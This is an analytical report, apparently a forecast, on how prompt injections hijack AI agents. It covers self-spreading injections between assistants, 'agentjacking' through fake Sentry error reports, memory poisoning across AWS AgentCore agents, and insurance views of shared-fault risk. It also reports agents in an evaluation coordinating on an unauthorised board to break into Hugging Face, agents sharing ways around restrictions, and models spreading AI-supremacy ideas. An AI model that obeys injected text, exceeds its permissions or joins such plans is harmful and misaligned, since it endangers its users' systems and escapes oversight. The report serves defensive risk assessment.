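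Assistants infected in the first 15 time steps went on to infect 1.3 to 2.1 others on average, depending on the model. This average, R, then fell below 1 as healthy assistants ran out. Of the infected assistants, 53% infected nobody, and the most infectious 20% caused 69% of the transmissions. In one run, a single file led directly or indirectly to 22 of the 30 infections and kept infecting new readers for 41 time steps. Clearing an assistant's memory would not end such an outbreak, because the assistant could be infected again by a file still in use.

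The measured values of R are weak evidence about real offices. The researchers scheduled the file exchanges so that outbreaks would neither die out immediately nor trivially reach everyone, which makes an early R above 1 less surprising. The small groups lower the measured R, since even a very infectious assistant soon runs out of new targets in a group of 30.

The attack also depended on a server that restored the hostile text in each new file. In a test on DeepSeek-V4-Flash without that server, one hostile file infected 21% of assistants in small groups, and the attack got past the first hop in 30% of runs. A company could therefore block the stronger version by limiting which outside servers its agents can contact.

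Developing the attack took much more work for some models than others. The researchers needed 4,002 test jobs to find a version that spread among GPT-5.6 Luna assistants, compared with 109 for the easiest model. They gave up on Grok 4.6 after 571 jobs because of the cost. By then about 20% of runs got past the first hop, so this result does not show that Grok is immune.

In June, while training GPT-5.6 to resist attacks, OpenAI discovered self-copying injections that work on its own models, according to CBINEWS's *AI版蠕虫攻击现身* (2026). The injections spread through email, files and Slack messages. OpenAI had told its automated attacker to look for text that would make a model repeat it, so the self-copying did not arise unprompted. *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections* (Cross, 2026) reports that OpenAI saw no effects outside simulated tool calls and now trains future models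 against such attacks.

### Why another experiment found less spread

In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026), from the Anthropic Fellows Program, the Swiss university EPFL and Anthropic, concluded that the risk is real but currently limited. They put six agents to work on a shared coding project. One agent started with instructions to spread an idea to the others by direct message. They counted another agent as infected if its final notes clearly advocated the idea.

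Mostly harmless ideas spread widely. In one run, a team of Claude Haiku 4.5 agents took up whale conservation and started a project on it. The idea that AI systems should dominate humans spread among agents running DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen 3.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, but not among those running Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 or GPT-5.4. Ideas also spread poorly when they had to pass through a single agent to reach the rest of the team. A brief warning about self-spreading ideas made agents almost completely immune to them.

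| | AgentWorm, from Zhang and colleagues | *Share-Borne AI Virus* | Mind Viruses, from Papadopoulos and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents | OpenClaw assistants in a shared chat | Assistants whose users exchange files | Six agents on a coding project |
| What spreads | Instructions for a harmful action | A goal chosen by the attacker | A belief or cause |
| Most resistant models tested | Kimi-K2.5, 40% success | GPT-5.6 Luna, 60–80% of agents reached | Claude and GPT-5.4, no spread of AI supremacy |
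| Effect of written warnings | Success fell from 65% to 37% at best | Not tested | Near-total immunity |
| Main doubt | Number of contacts assumed | Exchanges scheduled by the researchers | Small team, obvious ideas |

The results conflict less than they seem to, because DeepSeek V3.2 was susceptible in both experiments that included it, and Zhang and colleagues did not test the Claude and GPT models that resisted AI supremacy.

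An instruction's content also affects whether it spreads. A model may refuse to promote AI domination but follow an instruction that looks like routine office work. Zhang and colleagues worded their worm neutrally, and its success rate varied only from 57% to 69% across the three harmful actions. A forecast should therefore not assume that models will recognize an attack by its purpose.

The results for warnings are harder to reconcile. Zhang and colleagues' strongest warning told agents to reject the kind of change the worm made, yet the worm still succeeded in 37% of trials. Their attack had more chances to persuade each agent. It also stored its instructions alongside the owner's, and the models often gave both equal weight.

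### How many agents would stay infected

Zhang and colleagues used their results to project an outbreak among 40,000 OpenClaw agents, the number active in April 2026. In their model, each infected agent contacts *k* others per cycle and infects a share *s* of the healthy ones. Owners clean up a share γ of infected agents per cycle, and a cleaned agent can catch the worm again. The infected share eventually settles at

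**1 − [−ln(1 − γ)] / ln(1 + ks)**

Here ln(1 + *ks*) is the rate at which infections grow at the start, and −ln(1 − γ) is the rate at which owners remove them. If removal is faster than growth, the formula gives a negative number and the worm dies out.

With five contacts per cycle and the 40% success rate of the most resistant model, the growth rate is ln 3, or about 1.10. If owners clean up 5% of infected agents per cycle, the removal rate is about 0.05 and 95% of agents stay infected. If they clean up 50%, the removal rate is about 0.69 and 37% stay infected. A cycle-by-cycle calculation that allows two infected agents to contact the same target gives 94% and 32%, so the formula is a fair approximation.

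The figure of five contacts is an assumption, so the table shows how the lasting infected share changes with the number of contacts. It also includes a 3% success rate, which is close to what ready-made attacks achieve against GPT-5.6 Sol.

| Contacts per cycle | 40% success, 5% cleaned up | 40% success, 50% cleaned up | 3% success, 5% cleaned up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 72% | 0% | 0% |
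| 1 | 85% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 91% | 0% | 12% |
| 5 | 95% | 37% | 63% |
| 10 | 97% | 57% | 80% |

The worm persists only if *ks* exceeds γ/(1 − γ). With a 40% success rate (*s*) and 5% clean-up (γ), one contact every seven cycles is enough to sustain it, but one every eight is too few. If clean-up rises to 50%, the worm needs more than 2.5 contacts per cycle (*k*). Zhang and colleagues concluded that more frequent clean-up could not prevent a population-wide outbreak, but that is true only if agents have enough contacts.

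A cycle also has no fixed length in the model. A clean-up rate of 5% per cycle removes half of the infections in about 14 hours if a cycle lasts an hour, but in about 14 weeks if it lasts a week. A forecaster who doesn't know how often agents contact each other between clean-ups could defend almost any figure from 0% to 95%.

The projection also assumes that every agent runs on default settings. Sandboxed agents can't catch the worm, so they reduce the number of contacts it can infect. With five contacts and a 40% success rate, owners would have to sandbox about 97% of agents to stop the worm at the lower clean-up rate, but only half at the higher one. Voluntary adoption is unlikely to reach 97%, but sandboxing agents by default might, if few owners turned it off. Microsoft's default firewall similarly made it harder for worms to spread.

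### Who communicates with whom

The model assumes uniform mixing, in which any agent is equally likely to contact any other. Real contacts are uneven, which can make the projection far too high. Suppose 10% of OpenClaw agents share busy channels and each contacts 50 others per cycle, while the remaining 90% communicate only with their owners. The average is still five contacts, but the worm can infect at most 10% of agents through those channels, compared with 95% in the projection.

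Uneven contacts can also keep a worm alive when the model predicts it will die out. At an average of 0.1 contacts per agent per cycle, the table shows 0% of agents infected. But if 1% of agents make all of those contacts, ten each per cycle and only with one another, the worm persists in about 97% of that group, or nearly 400 of the 40,000 agents.

Repeated contact with the same agents also limits the spread. In the projection with 40% success and 5% clean-up, an early infected agent infects about 21 others before its owner cleans it up (1.10 ÷ 0.051). But an agent that always communicates with the same five others can directly infect at most five, however long it stays infected.

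A study of much larger simulated populations supports the concern about hubs. In *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026) modelled 1,000 to 100,000 agents whose behaviour they based on four language models. The agents first agreed on which of two words to use. The researchers then added stubborn agents that always used the other word, and measured how many it took to change the other agents' choice. In the most uneven network, the median number needed was 3% of the population when the stubborn agents were hubs, 16% when they were placed at random, and 35% when they had the fewest connections.

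For most models, these networks were also easier to switch to a new convention than populations where every agent was equally likely to interact with any other. The percentages don't carry over to hijacking, because changing a convention takes repeated persuasion, while a single hostile message can be enough to hijack an agent. But the results suggest that an attacker who reaches a few well-connected agents, such as those that handle shared inboxes, could achieve as much as one who reaches several times as many chosen at random.

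### A simpler threshold

Wang and Saxena studied AI agents that trade shares and proposed a simpler formula:

**R = k × p**

Here *k* is the number of agents that read each message, and *p* is the chance that a reader both follows the hostile instruction and passes it on. The values of *p* come from published attack success rates. At 10.7%, the rate for Claude Opus 4.6, R rises above 1 when ten agents read each message. At 29.6%, the rate for Gemini 3.1 Pro, four readers are enough.

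An R slightly above 1 usually doesn't lead to a large outbreak, because the first few infected agents may happen to infect nobody. Wang and Saxena calculated that, at the Opus 4.6 rate, one infected agent has a 14% chance of starting a lasting outbreak with 10 readers and an 85% chance with 20.

At more recent success rates, a message needs more readers for R to exceed 1. It needs 34 at a rate of 3% and more than 1,000 at 0.1%. The true numbers are probably higher, since an agent that obeys a hostile instruction may still fail to pass it on. An attacker who has trained on the exact task, with a success rate of 13% to 38%, would need three to eight readers. If developers cut the success rate tenfold but ten times as many agents read each message, R stays the same.

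The formula covers one message, but an infected agent can send many, so R over the whole infection also depends on how long it lasts. Suppose a hijacked email agent writes to ten new agents a day, and 3% of them become infected. R is 0.3 if the infection lasts one day, but 4.2 if it lasts two weeks. If only 0.1% become infected, R is 0.01 for one day and 0.14 for two weeks. Whether an attack can survive a restart may therefore matter as much as how well the model resists it.

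Wang and Saxena also describe a kind of spread that R does not capture. If a hijacked trading agent sells heavily, the price falls, and other agents may sell in response. Their owners lose money even though nobody has hijacked those agents, so a count of hijackings would include only one case and leave out most of the harm.

### Agents that recruit one another

The largest real case of agents spreading harmful behaviour occurred in July 2026, when OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face with no outside attacker involved. According to an investigation by METR (an independent evaluator) and Redwood, summarised in *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (Wu, Ying et al., 2026), about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 joined the attack.

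The case shows that hundreds of capable agents can join a harmful plan when they can communicate, although these were not hijackings. It does not give a value for R, because some agents may have thought of the plan independently or found the board through information they all had. Wu and colleagues note that nobody has established how the agents converged. Separately, agents that identified themselves as OpenAI systems made about 18,000 posts on a public wiki, some of which shared answers and ways around restrictions.

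Wu and colleagues explain such events as an epidemic. Occasionally an agent starts a harmful plan by itself, other agents adopt it, and some later correct themselves. Their tests of adoption in 20 simulated workplace scenarios show that a model that seldom starts harmful plans can still readily adopt them. Four models caused harm in 0 to 5% of runs on normal tasks, but in 40 to 95% when they inherited a harmful task already under way and were told to continue. One DeepSeek model caused harm in 40% of runs when it was given the harmful request directly, and in 85% when it inherited the task.

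The experiment covered only one transfer between agents, so it didn't measure whether a hijacking spreads along a chain. It also ran each scenario only once per model and condition. Wu and colleagues calculated that seeing no harm in 20 normal runs is compatible with a true rate of harm of almost 14%. But they found that a route for spread can exist by accident. In one popular tool for testing coding agents, two environments that were supposed to be separate could exchange data under the default settings.

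Prompt injections have already appeared on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. *Share-Borne AI Virus* cites a count of 506 posts containing them within 72 hours. The count does not show whether any agent obeyed or copied the injections.

### Measurements that would settle the question

Running the same attacks on the same models could resolve the disagreement between the experiments. The most useful test would include the newest Claude, GPT and Gemini models with their usual safeguards on, and would compare an obviously harmful goal with an instruction that looks routine. It should also let the attacker adapt to any warning, since many defences that stopped fixed attacks have failed against adaptive ones.

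Laboratory tests can't measure how many contacts agents have. Companies that run agents for email and shared documents could measure this from their logs, without reading the content, by counting how many other agents open what each agent writes. They should publish the whole distribution, because with an average of five contacts, nearly every agent could be at risk or 90% could be out of reach. They should also report how many contacts are new and how long an agent keeps instructions from outside.

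A company could then safely test spread on its own network by planting 100 harmless marked instructions, each asking an agent to include a code word in its next document. If 20 other agents picked up the code word from those documents and four more picked it up from them, R would be about 0.2. Investigators of real attacks could estimate R from cluster sizes, as researchers do for human diseases.

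Until such data exist, an R of 0.01 to 0.3 is a reasonable starting assumption for well-protected commercial agents, based on the email example with infections that last a day. Spread would then add between 1% and 43% to the number of hijackings that attackers cause directly. For self-hosted agents that share channels and run without a sandbox, a forecast should allow for an R above 1. The number of agents in those channels would limit any outbreak, but nobody has published a count.

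## How one shared fault can expose many agents at once

An attacker can hijack many agents at once without a worm by exploiting a shared fault, a weakness in a model, connector, add-on or cloud service that the agents all depend on. Researchers demonstrated two such faults in 2026. In one demonstration, agents at more than 100 organisations ran an outsider's test code. A criminal attack of this kind could become a systemic incident, in which one cause compromises agents at many unrelated organisations faster than they can respond case by case.

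An attack through a shared fault can hijack many agents whatever its reproduction number, because the attacker can reach every agent directly or alter something they all load. If 10,000 agents install the same malicious update, all 10,000 can be hijacked even though none of them spreads the attack to another agent.

### The layers that agents share

| Shared layer | Agents that a fault could expose | What an attacker would still need |
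|---|---|---|
| Model | All agents that run on the model | A way to get hostile text to each agent |
| Agent software | All agents on the affected version | A way to reach each installation |
| Connector | All agents that use the connector | Control of the connector, or of content it fetches |
| Add-on marketplace | All agents whose owners install the add-on | Enough installations |
| Cloud permissions | Other agents in the same customer's account | One agent to deceive at each customer |

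A fault in a model affects the most agents, but the attacker has to deliver hostile text to each one. Faults in agent software can give more direct control. *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Flaws Could Expose AWS Credentials* (Mascellino, 2026) reports two flaws in a developer kit from Amazon Web Services (AWS) that could let attackers run commands in agents' sandboxes and access AWS login details.

Companies also often share connectors among their own agents. Zenity Labs' *Inside the Agent Stack* describes an AWS gateway that gives agents across an organisation a central registry of tools. A malicious tool in that registry would be available to all of them. Marketplaces create the same problem for agents with unrelated owners, as happened with the malicious OpenClaw add-ons.

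An attacker could also break into the company that runs the agents. Recorded Future's *Emerging Enterprise Security Risks of AI* describes a hypothetical case in which a single break-in at a personal assistant platform lets a criminal use the agents to search users' email and files for secrets, then send blackmail messages to thousands of people at once.

A few companies supply most of the models. The investment firm Menlo Ventures, which has a stake in Anthropic, estimated that Anthropic received 40% of businesses' spending on language models in 2025, OpenAI 27% and Google 21%. If agents were split the same way, two agents chosen at random would use the same company's models about 28% of the time (0.40² + 0.27² + 0.21² ≈ 0.28). Agents on different models may still share a connector or a cloud provider.

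### Agentjacking through error reports

The service Sentry collects error reports from apps and websites. It accepts reports from anyone with a project's key, which is public by design. In June 2026 the security company Tenet showed that a false report could hijack coding agents that read Sentry through a connector, an attack it called "agentjacking". When a developer asked the agent to fix recent errors, the agent mistook the outsider's text for Sentry's own advice and ran code with the developer's permissions.

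The Next Web's *Agentjacking* reports that attacks succeeded 85% of the time in controlled tests on Claude Code, Cursor and Codex, even when the agents had instructions to ignore untrusted data. That is far above the 0.1% to 3% assumed earlier for ready-made attacks on recent models. One likely reason is that the developer had asked the agent to act on the reports, so following advice in them looked like part of the task.

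Tenet also tested the attack outside the laboratory. According to Hackread's *Agentjacking*, agents at more than 100 organisations ran Tenet's harmless test code, including one at a technology company worth about $250 billion. Tenet Security's *A Fake Bug Report Hijacks Your AI Coding Agent* (2026) instead reports more than 100 agents, which could mean fewer organisations.

The larger figure, 2,388, is the number of organisations whose exposed keys would have let an outsider submit false reports. Multiplying it by 85% would give about 2,030 hijackings, but that assumes every organisation had an agent connected to Sentry and a developer who asked it to investigate errors. The real-world test can't show the share of organisations where agents ran the code unless we know how many received a false report. That share was about 4% if Tenet sent reports to all 2,388 organisations, but above 80%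 if it sent them to only 120.

Muncaster (2026), in *New “Agentjacking” Attacks Could Hijack AI Coding Agents*, reports Tenet's extrapolation that an attacker could send one prepared attack to thousands of projects at once. The false reports could all arrive within minutes, but each hijacking would happen only when a developer asked an agent to look at the errors. The hijackings might therefore be spread over days, giving Sentry and its customers some time to react. Tenet specialises in securing agents, so it benefits commercially if companies take the threat seriously.

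Tenet told Sentry about the problem on 3 June. Sentry acknowledged it but declined to fix the underlying cause, which it called "technically not defensible", and added a filter for the specific text in Tenet's demonstration. Sentry has a reason for its position, because its service exists to accept reports from the public. The Next Web points out that support tickets, GitHub issues and documentation carry the same risk. The fault can stay open for a long time if services and agent makers each consider the other responsible for fixing it.

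### One deceived agent in an AWS account

The second demonstration involved AgentCore, AWS's platform for running agents. *AgentCorruption* (Cornelißen, 2026) describes the attack, which the security company Zenity published on 8 October. Zenity's researchers built a simple agent and persuaded it, in a chat, to hand over its temporary AWS credentials. A stranger could try the same kind of direct attack on a company's public chatbot.

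AgentCore runs every agent in its own virtual machine, which should keep a hijacked agent from reaching the others. But AWS's default permissions gave each agent access to all the other AgentCore agents in the same account and region. With one agent's credentials, the researchers could download the other agents' code, read private conversations, retrieve stored keys for outside services and call agents meant only for internal use.

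They could also alter other agents' memories so that those agents took instructions from the attacker before every reply. The stolen credentials expired within hours, but the altered memories would have stayed.

Unit 42 had already found a similar problem in AgentCore's starter toolkit, which created permissions that applied across a customer's whole account. SecureW2's *AWS Bedrock ‘Agent God Mode’* dates that research to 8 April. Two research teams therefore support the finding that one agent could reach all the others in the same account.

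Neither finding shows an attacker crossing from one customer to another. The attack could compromise every agent at one company, but to cause a systemic incident, an attacker would have to repeat it at many companies that had both a public agent and the default permissions. In a hypothetical case where 1,000 customers met those conditions and had 50 agents each, an attacker would need 1,000 successful conversations to reach all 50,000 agents, though software could hold those conversations in parallel. Zenity's demonstration does not measure how many customers were exposed.

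Zenity reported the access to credentials on 25 December 2025 and the broad permissions on 12 January 2026. In February AWS made the credentials harder to obtain. Zenity found the default permissions unchanged on 22 June and much narrower on 29 September. The broad default therefore lasted between 161 and 260 days after Zenity reported it.

AWS does not consider this a vulnerability. A spokesperson said the research described "expected and documented behavior", and AWS told Unit 42 that the toolkit's automatic permissions "should never be used in a production system". But someone whose agent already works has little reason to replace its default permissions, so settings meant for testing can easily end up in real use.

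### A million agents with the same average risk

Suppose a million agents each have a 0.1% chance of being hijacked in a year. The expected number of hijackings is 1,000, whether the risks are separate or shared. If the risk is shared, there is a 0.1% chance that attackers use one fault to hijack all million agents that year.

| | Independent risks | One shared fault |
|---|---|---|
| Average per year | 1,000 | 1,000 |
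| Typical year | 940 to 1,060 | 0 |
| Standard deviation | 32 | 31,600 |
| Worst year in a thousand | About 1,100 | 1,000,000 |

Most real cases lie between these extremes. If each of *N* agents has a yearly chance *p* of being hijacked, and any two agents' outcomes have a correlation of ρ, the variance of the yearly count is

**N × p × (1 − p) × [1 + (N − 1) × ρ]**

With a million agents, a correlation (ρ) of just 0.001 raises the standard deviation of the number hijacked from 32 to about 1,000, which is as large as the average. A correlation that small would be almost impossible to detect by comparing pairs of agents.

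Spreading agents across more providers makes the worst event smaller but doesn't change the average number of agents exposed each year. If ten unconnected providers each serve 100,000 agents, and each has a 0.1% yearly chance of a fault that exposes all its agents, some provider will have such a fault in about 1% of years. These events are ten times as frequent and a tenth of the size as they would be if one provider with the same yearly risk served all one million agents. Smaller events are easier to recover from, but the benefit shrinks if all ten providers rely on the same connector.

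Past hijacking counts are much more useful for estimating independent risks than for estimating the risk from a rare shared fault. A single year with 1,000 independent hijackings fixes the underlying rate to within about 6%. But if a shared fault has never caused a mass hijacking in ten years, its yearly chance of causing one could still be as high as 26%, since a risk that high would produce ten years without one about one time in 20 (0.74¹⁰ ≈ 0.05). With a million agents exposed, that would mean an average of 260,000 hijackings a year. Showing that the chance was below 0.1% would take about 3,000 years without a mass hijacking, and companies replace models and connectors long before that.

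Near misses can provide better evidence. If researchers find five faults a year that could each expose agents at many companies, and criminals have a 2% chance of exploiting each one before it is fixed, the chance of at least one mass hijacking in a year is about 10% (1 − 0.98⁵ ≈ 0.096). The 2% is a guess, but forecasters can count the faults and measure how long they go unfixed.

### How insurers model shared losses

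Insurers call this problem accumulation, where one cause leads to claims on many policies. Catastrophe modellers list possible events, such as the failure of a large cloud provider. They then estimate how likely each event is, work out which customers depend on the provider, and add up the losses. CyberCube, which builds such models, describes a cyber event by its attacker, methods, single point of failure, effects and loss. It lists prompt injection as one of the new methods and says that losses from AI-assisted attacks generally still fall under cyber and crime policies.

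Insurance Times (2026) reported in April that, according to CyberCube, insurers treat AI threats as a multiplier of existing risks rather than a separate class. CyberCube wants modellers to start including AI. It argues that if AI becomes core infrastructure, cloud, computing and model providers could become shared points of failure and would need explicit modelling.

Actuarial Review's *AI Generates Single Point of Failure Rethink* reports a more skeptical view from analysts at the reinsurance broker Guy Carpenter. They think AI alone does not create the kind of single point of failure that usually matters in catastrophe modeling, though it is likely to make cyber events more frequent and severe. The AgentCore flaw partly fits this view, since AgentCore belongs to AWS, which a model may already include as a point of failure. Agentjacking fits it less well, because a map of cloud providers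 would not show which customers had connected a coding agent to Sentry.

The insurer Chubb expects AI losses to become more correlated as reliance on vendors grows. Baiju Devani of Armilla, who co-wrote a report with the broker Lockton, describes systemic AI events as inevitable. Armilla arranges AI insurance, so it has an interest in that conclusion.

In the Lloyd's of London market, where many insurers share large risks, the Lloyd's Market Association (2026) has published AI loss scenarios for different classes of insurance. They include AI that releases confidential information and a systemic failure of automated vehicles. Another scenario, marked as removed, combined several of the liability losses into one event. The scenarios help insurers find gaps in their policies, but they do not provide the probabilities that a forecast needs.

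Policies sold in 2026 cap what insurers can lose on each customer. AgentInsured reports that Lloyd's-backed AI liability cover arranged by Armilla has total limits of $25 million or more per organisation, while a rival programme from Testudo offers up to $9.25 million. In February, Armilla and the insurer Chaucer launched a product that combines a cyber policy with an AI liability policy and sets out in advance how losses are divided between them. Without that agreement, a hijacking victim might have to argue over which policy applied.

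Capping each customer's coverage does little to protect an insurer from a shared fault. Suppose an insurer has 1,000 customers with $9.25 million limits, each with a 0.1% yearly chance of a full claim. The expected cost is $9.25 million a year. If the risks are independent, the insurer will have three claims or fewer in 98% of years, costing at most $28 million. If one fault causes a full claim from every customer, the insurer owes $9.25 billion at once.

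Insurers can also ask customers to reduce the risk. CyberCube recommends basing cover partly on how a company governs its agents' permissions, keeps logs and separates duties. Recorded Future expects insurers to demand human checks and evidence that agents resist prompt injection. These controls would lower each customer's risk, but companies that meet every requirement can still all depend on the same provider.

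### Why past losses understate the worst case

Cyber losses are heavy-tailed, which means that a few very large events account for much of the total. Maillart and Sornette (2010), in *Heavy-tailed distribution of cyber-risks*, studied thefts of personal data and found that the chance of a breach exposing more than *V* people's records fell roughly in proportion to

**V^(−0.7)**

A breach ten times as large was therefore only about five times as rare (10^0.7 ≈ 5). Each tenfold increase in size adds about twice as many stolen records to the total as the one before, until breaches reach the size of the largest databases. An average over a few ordinary years will usually be too low, because it leaves out the rare, very large breaches that account for most of the stolen records.

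Edwards, Hofmeyr and Forrest (2016), in *Hype and Heavy Tails*, found that a log-normal distribution described breach sizes well. That distribution also allows for very large events, but makes the most extreme ones rarer than the formula above does. In both studies, the average breach is a poor guide to the largest. Both measured stolen records, and hijacked agents may follow a different pattern, but shared faults are one way that very large incidents could arise among agents too.

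### The CrowdStrike outage

The best-measured recent case of a shared fault was an accident. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed Windows computers. Microsoft estimated that it affected 8.5 million machines, less than 1% of all Windows machines.

That small share included many important computers. The insurance company Parametrix estimated that the outage hit about a quarter of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, and cost them $5.4 billion in direct losses, or about $43 million each on average. It expected insurance to cover only 10% to 20% of the losses. A forecast that counted machines without considering who owned them would have badly underestimated the damage, as would a forecast that counted agents without considering what they can access.

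CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but computers that had already crashed could not download a correction, so staff had to repair many of them by hand. About 97% of the affected systems were working again after six days.

The outage shows how many organisations one supplier can disrupt within two hours, but not how likely an attacker is to do it deliberately. It was also obvious, whereas a quiet theft of files through hijacked agents could go unnoticed.

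### Whether central providers can repair everyone at once

Central providers can also limit the harm from shared faults, because one repair can protect all their customers. Suppose an attack hijacks 1% of the remaining vulnerable agents each day. If the provider blocks it after one day, it hijacks only 1% of them. If every company has to fix the flaw itself and takes 62 days, the average time for flaws reported through HackerOne, it hijacks 46% (1 − 0.99⁶² ≈ 0.46). With a thousand small suppliers, there might be no single huge event but more hijackings in total, especially if few of the suppliers could afford a security team.

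Large providers can also look for faults before attackers do. EconoTimes' *AWS Uses Automated Reasoning to Verify AI-Agent Access Controls* (2026) describes Greenlight, which uses automated reasoning, a form of mathematical logic, to check what agents can access. Such a check could in principle catch permissions as broad as AgentCore's old default before any customer used them.

This advantage depends on the provider agreeing that something needs fixing. Sentry blocked one text but left the cause in place, and AWS took at least five months to narrow permissions that it regarded as working as intended. Even a repair within a day would do little against an attack that reached every agent in ten minutes.

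Providers cannot fix some shared software themselves because customers run their own copies. AWS (2026) disclosed a flaw in a connector for its security agent that could give an attacker a company's private code and the credentials in it. Customers had to install the new version themselves, and anyone who had adapted the code had to patch their own copy. The new version could not recover a storage name that an outsider had already registered, so AWS advised customers to check who owned theirs. Similarly, narrower permissions in AgentCore would not remove false memories that an attacker had already planted.

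The channel that delivers repairs to everyone can also deliver a fault, as CrowdStrike's did. Providers can reduce this risk by sending each update to a small group first. If a provider with a million agents starts with 1% of them and notices a fault within the hour, the fault affects 10,000 agents instead of a million. But when the update is an urgent repair, the other 990,000 stay vulnerable while the provider waits.

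## Published forecasts, and a forecast built from the parts

Hijackings caused by content that agents read will probably about triple in 2027, but the evidence is compatible with anything from a 40% fall to a fifteenfold rise. This estimate multiplies the growth rates of the number of agents, the amount each one reads, the share of that content that is hostile, and the chance that hostile content hijacks an agent that reads it. Most published forecasts also predict growth, but few include a number that can be checked. The chance of a systemic incident has to be estimated separately, and is roughly 10% for the year.

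### Gartner's forecasts for 2028

Gartner, a research and advisory firm, is unusual in attaching numbers and dates to its forecasts. Intelligent CXO's *By 2028, a quarter of enterprise breaches will be traced back to AI* (2024) reports its prediction that by 2028 a quarter of enterprise breaches would trace back to abuse of AI agents by outsiders or malicious insiders. In June 2026, Gartner (2026) kept the share and the year but changed the event, and now expects the breaches to come through "agent-based attack surfaces" because of poorly managed machine identities and weak policy controls.

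Neither version is a forecast of hijackings, in which an outsider redirects an agent. The first would count cases where an employee misuses the company's own agent, and the second could count cases where a thief logs in with an agent's stolen password.

The forecast also implies that agents already play a part in a noticeable share of breaches. A 25% share means one agent-related breach for every three others. If agent-related breaches triple each year and other breaches stay level, the ratio between them rises ninefold in two years. Reaching 25% at the end of 2028 would then require one agent-related breach for every 27 others at the end of 2026, or about 3.6% of the total.

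Gartner (2026) published two forecasts in April that are more useful because they include starting points. It expects 25% of companies' generative AI applications to have at least five minor security incidents a year by 2028, up from 9% in 2025, and 15% to have at least one major incident a year by 2029, up from 3%. Gartner's main reason is the spread of the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting agents to tools, whose designers put ease of use ahead of security.

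If incidents were independent and every application faced the same risk, these shares would imply that the average number of major incidents per application grows by roughly 50% a year. The average for minor incidents would grow by only about 13% a year, because a small rise in the average pushes many more applications past the threshold of five. Gartner published no method with its figures, which include accidents as well as attacks.

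Two other Gartner forecasts are less informative about how often agents will be hijacked. In March, Gartner (2026) predicted that by 2028, half of companies' incident response effort would go to incidents involving custom-built AI applications. That could happen with few incidents if each took a long time to investigate. Gartner's *Predicts 2026* forecasts that abuse of task-driven agents will cost four times as much as abuse of multi-agent systems through 2027. That ratio could hold whether hijackings rose or fell.

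### Forecasts that are already due

Some of the earliest checkable predictions come from the *ICLR 2025 Prompt Injection Poll* (2025), which informally asked 22 researchers around a machine learning conference what the worst outcome of prompt injection would be in 2025. The most popular answers were that coding agents would write malicious code (12 people) and that agents would leak private data (11). Some people gave both.

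A few respondents were more specific. Yiming Zhang of Carnegie Mellon University guessed that damage would stay below $10 million by the end of the year. Juliette Pluto of Google DeepMind predicted that no indirect prompt injection in the wild would make the news in two major publications. Javier Rando of ETH Zurich expected criminals to find other attacks that paid better for less effort.

The public record fits these cautious predictions, since Brodt and colleagues' list of "promptware" cases contains no criminal hijackings from 2025. The largest theft they cite from that year was about $100,000, and it may not have involved hostile content. Unrecorded losses could be higher. The majority predicted the right target but a year too early, as coding agents featured in most of the known cases from 2026.

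Forecasting sites have hosted few questions about hijacking itself. On Metaculus, dschwarz and will_aldred (2023) asked whether people would widely blame an AI cyberattack for an infrastructure disaster costing over $1 billion in a G20 country before 2025. Forecasters gave it a 1% chance, and it didn't happen. That is weak evidence of skill, because the same outcome would also have been likely under a 10% forecast.

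*Computer-use AI agent gets scammed / falls victim to a phishing attack* (2025), a question on Manifold, where people bet play money, came closer to the subject. Traders put the chance at 86% during the year. A single agent giving away a password would have been enough for a yes, so even a correct answer would be almost no help in estimating how often this happens.

Google Cloud's *Cybersecurity Forecast 2026* predicted that the year would bring a "significant rise" in prompt injection attacks, a move from demonstrations to large-scale data theft and sabotage, and more attackers using agents of their own. Greenberg (2025) writes in *Preparing for Threats to Come* that Google's security leaders based the forecast on trends they were already seeing. Google sells security services, so it gains when companies worry about such attacks.

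Google was probably right to forecast a significant rise, though it didn't define "significant". Its scans found 32% more malicious cases on the web in February than in November. Mandiant (2026), Google's incident response business, also handled many break-ins linked to a group called TeamPCP in March. The group's methods included tampering with shared software and using prompt injection to manipulate coding assistants and AI security scanners.

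The evidence for large-scale theft and sabotage is more limited. In one of Mandiant's cases, an attacker took over a developer's session with a coding assistant at a software company, and the assistant recommended a poisoned package. After the recommendation was accepted, the attacker released a worm into about 100 of the company's code repositories and stole its source code. The attacker then poisoned one of the company's own packages, which infected a second employee. Most of the damage came from an ordinary worm inside one company. Mandiant doesn't report how many agents TeamPCP manipulated in all.

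Google's third forecast came true. In November, Google Threat Intelligence Group reported that attackers were increasingly moving from simple prompts to systems of several autonomous agents. Google is the main source of evidence on all three of its own forecasts, so an outside check would be useful.

The first prediction in *11 cybersecurity predictions and how to prepare for 2026*, by Tanium, another security vendor, was that criminals would hijack a trusted commercial agent platform and use it to attack others. No public case clearly fits. No outside attacker was behind the OpenAI agents' attack on Hugging Face, and researchers, not criminals, demonstrated the flaws in Amazon's AgentCore.

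The Cline compromise in February installed OpenClaw with full access on thousands of machines. A blog post written just afterward, *The first AI agent worm is months away, if that*, treated the attack as the first hint of a worm for that reason. About nine months later, nobody has publicly confirmed a worm that spreads from agent to agent.

| Forecast | Deadline | Result by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
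| AI cyberattack causes a $1 billion disaster, 1% chance, from dschwarz and will_aldred's question | End of 2024 | Did not happen |
| Prompt injection causes under $10 million of damage, from the *ICLR 2025 Prompt Injection Poll* | End of 2025 | Probably right |
| Significant rise in prompt injection, from Google Cloud | End of 2026 | Probably right, but no number to test |
| Move to large-scale theft and sabotage, from Google Cloud | End of 2026 | Partly right |
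| Attackers increasingly use agents, from Google Cloud | End of 2026 | Right |
| Agent platform hijacked to attack others, from Tanium | End of 2026 | No clear case |
| First agent worm, from *The first AI agent worm is months away, if that* | "Months" | No confirmed case |

The forecasts of a general rise did better than the forecasts of a particular dramatic event, partly because they are much easier to get right. A forecast that hijackings will rise would be correct whether they grew by 5% or fiftyfold.

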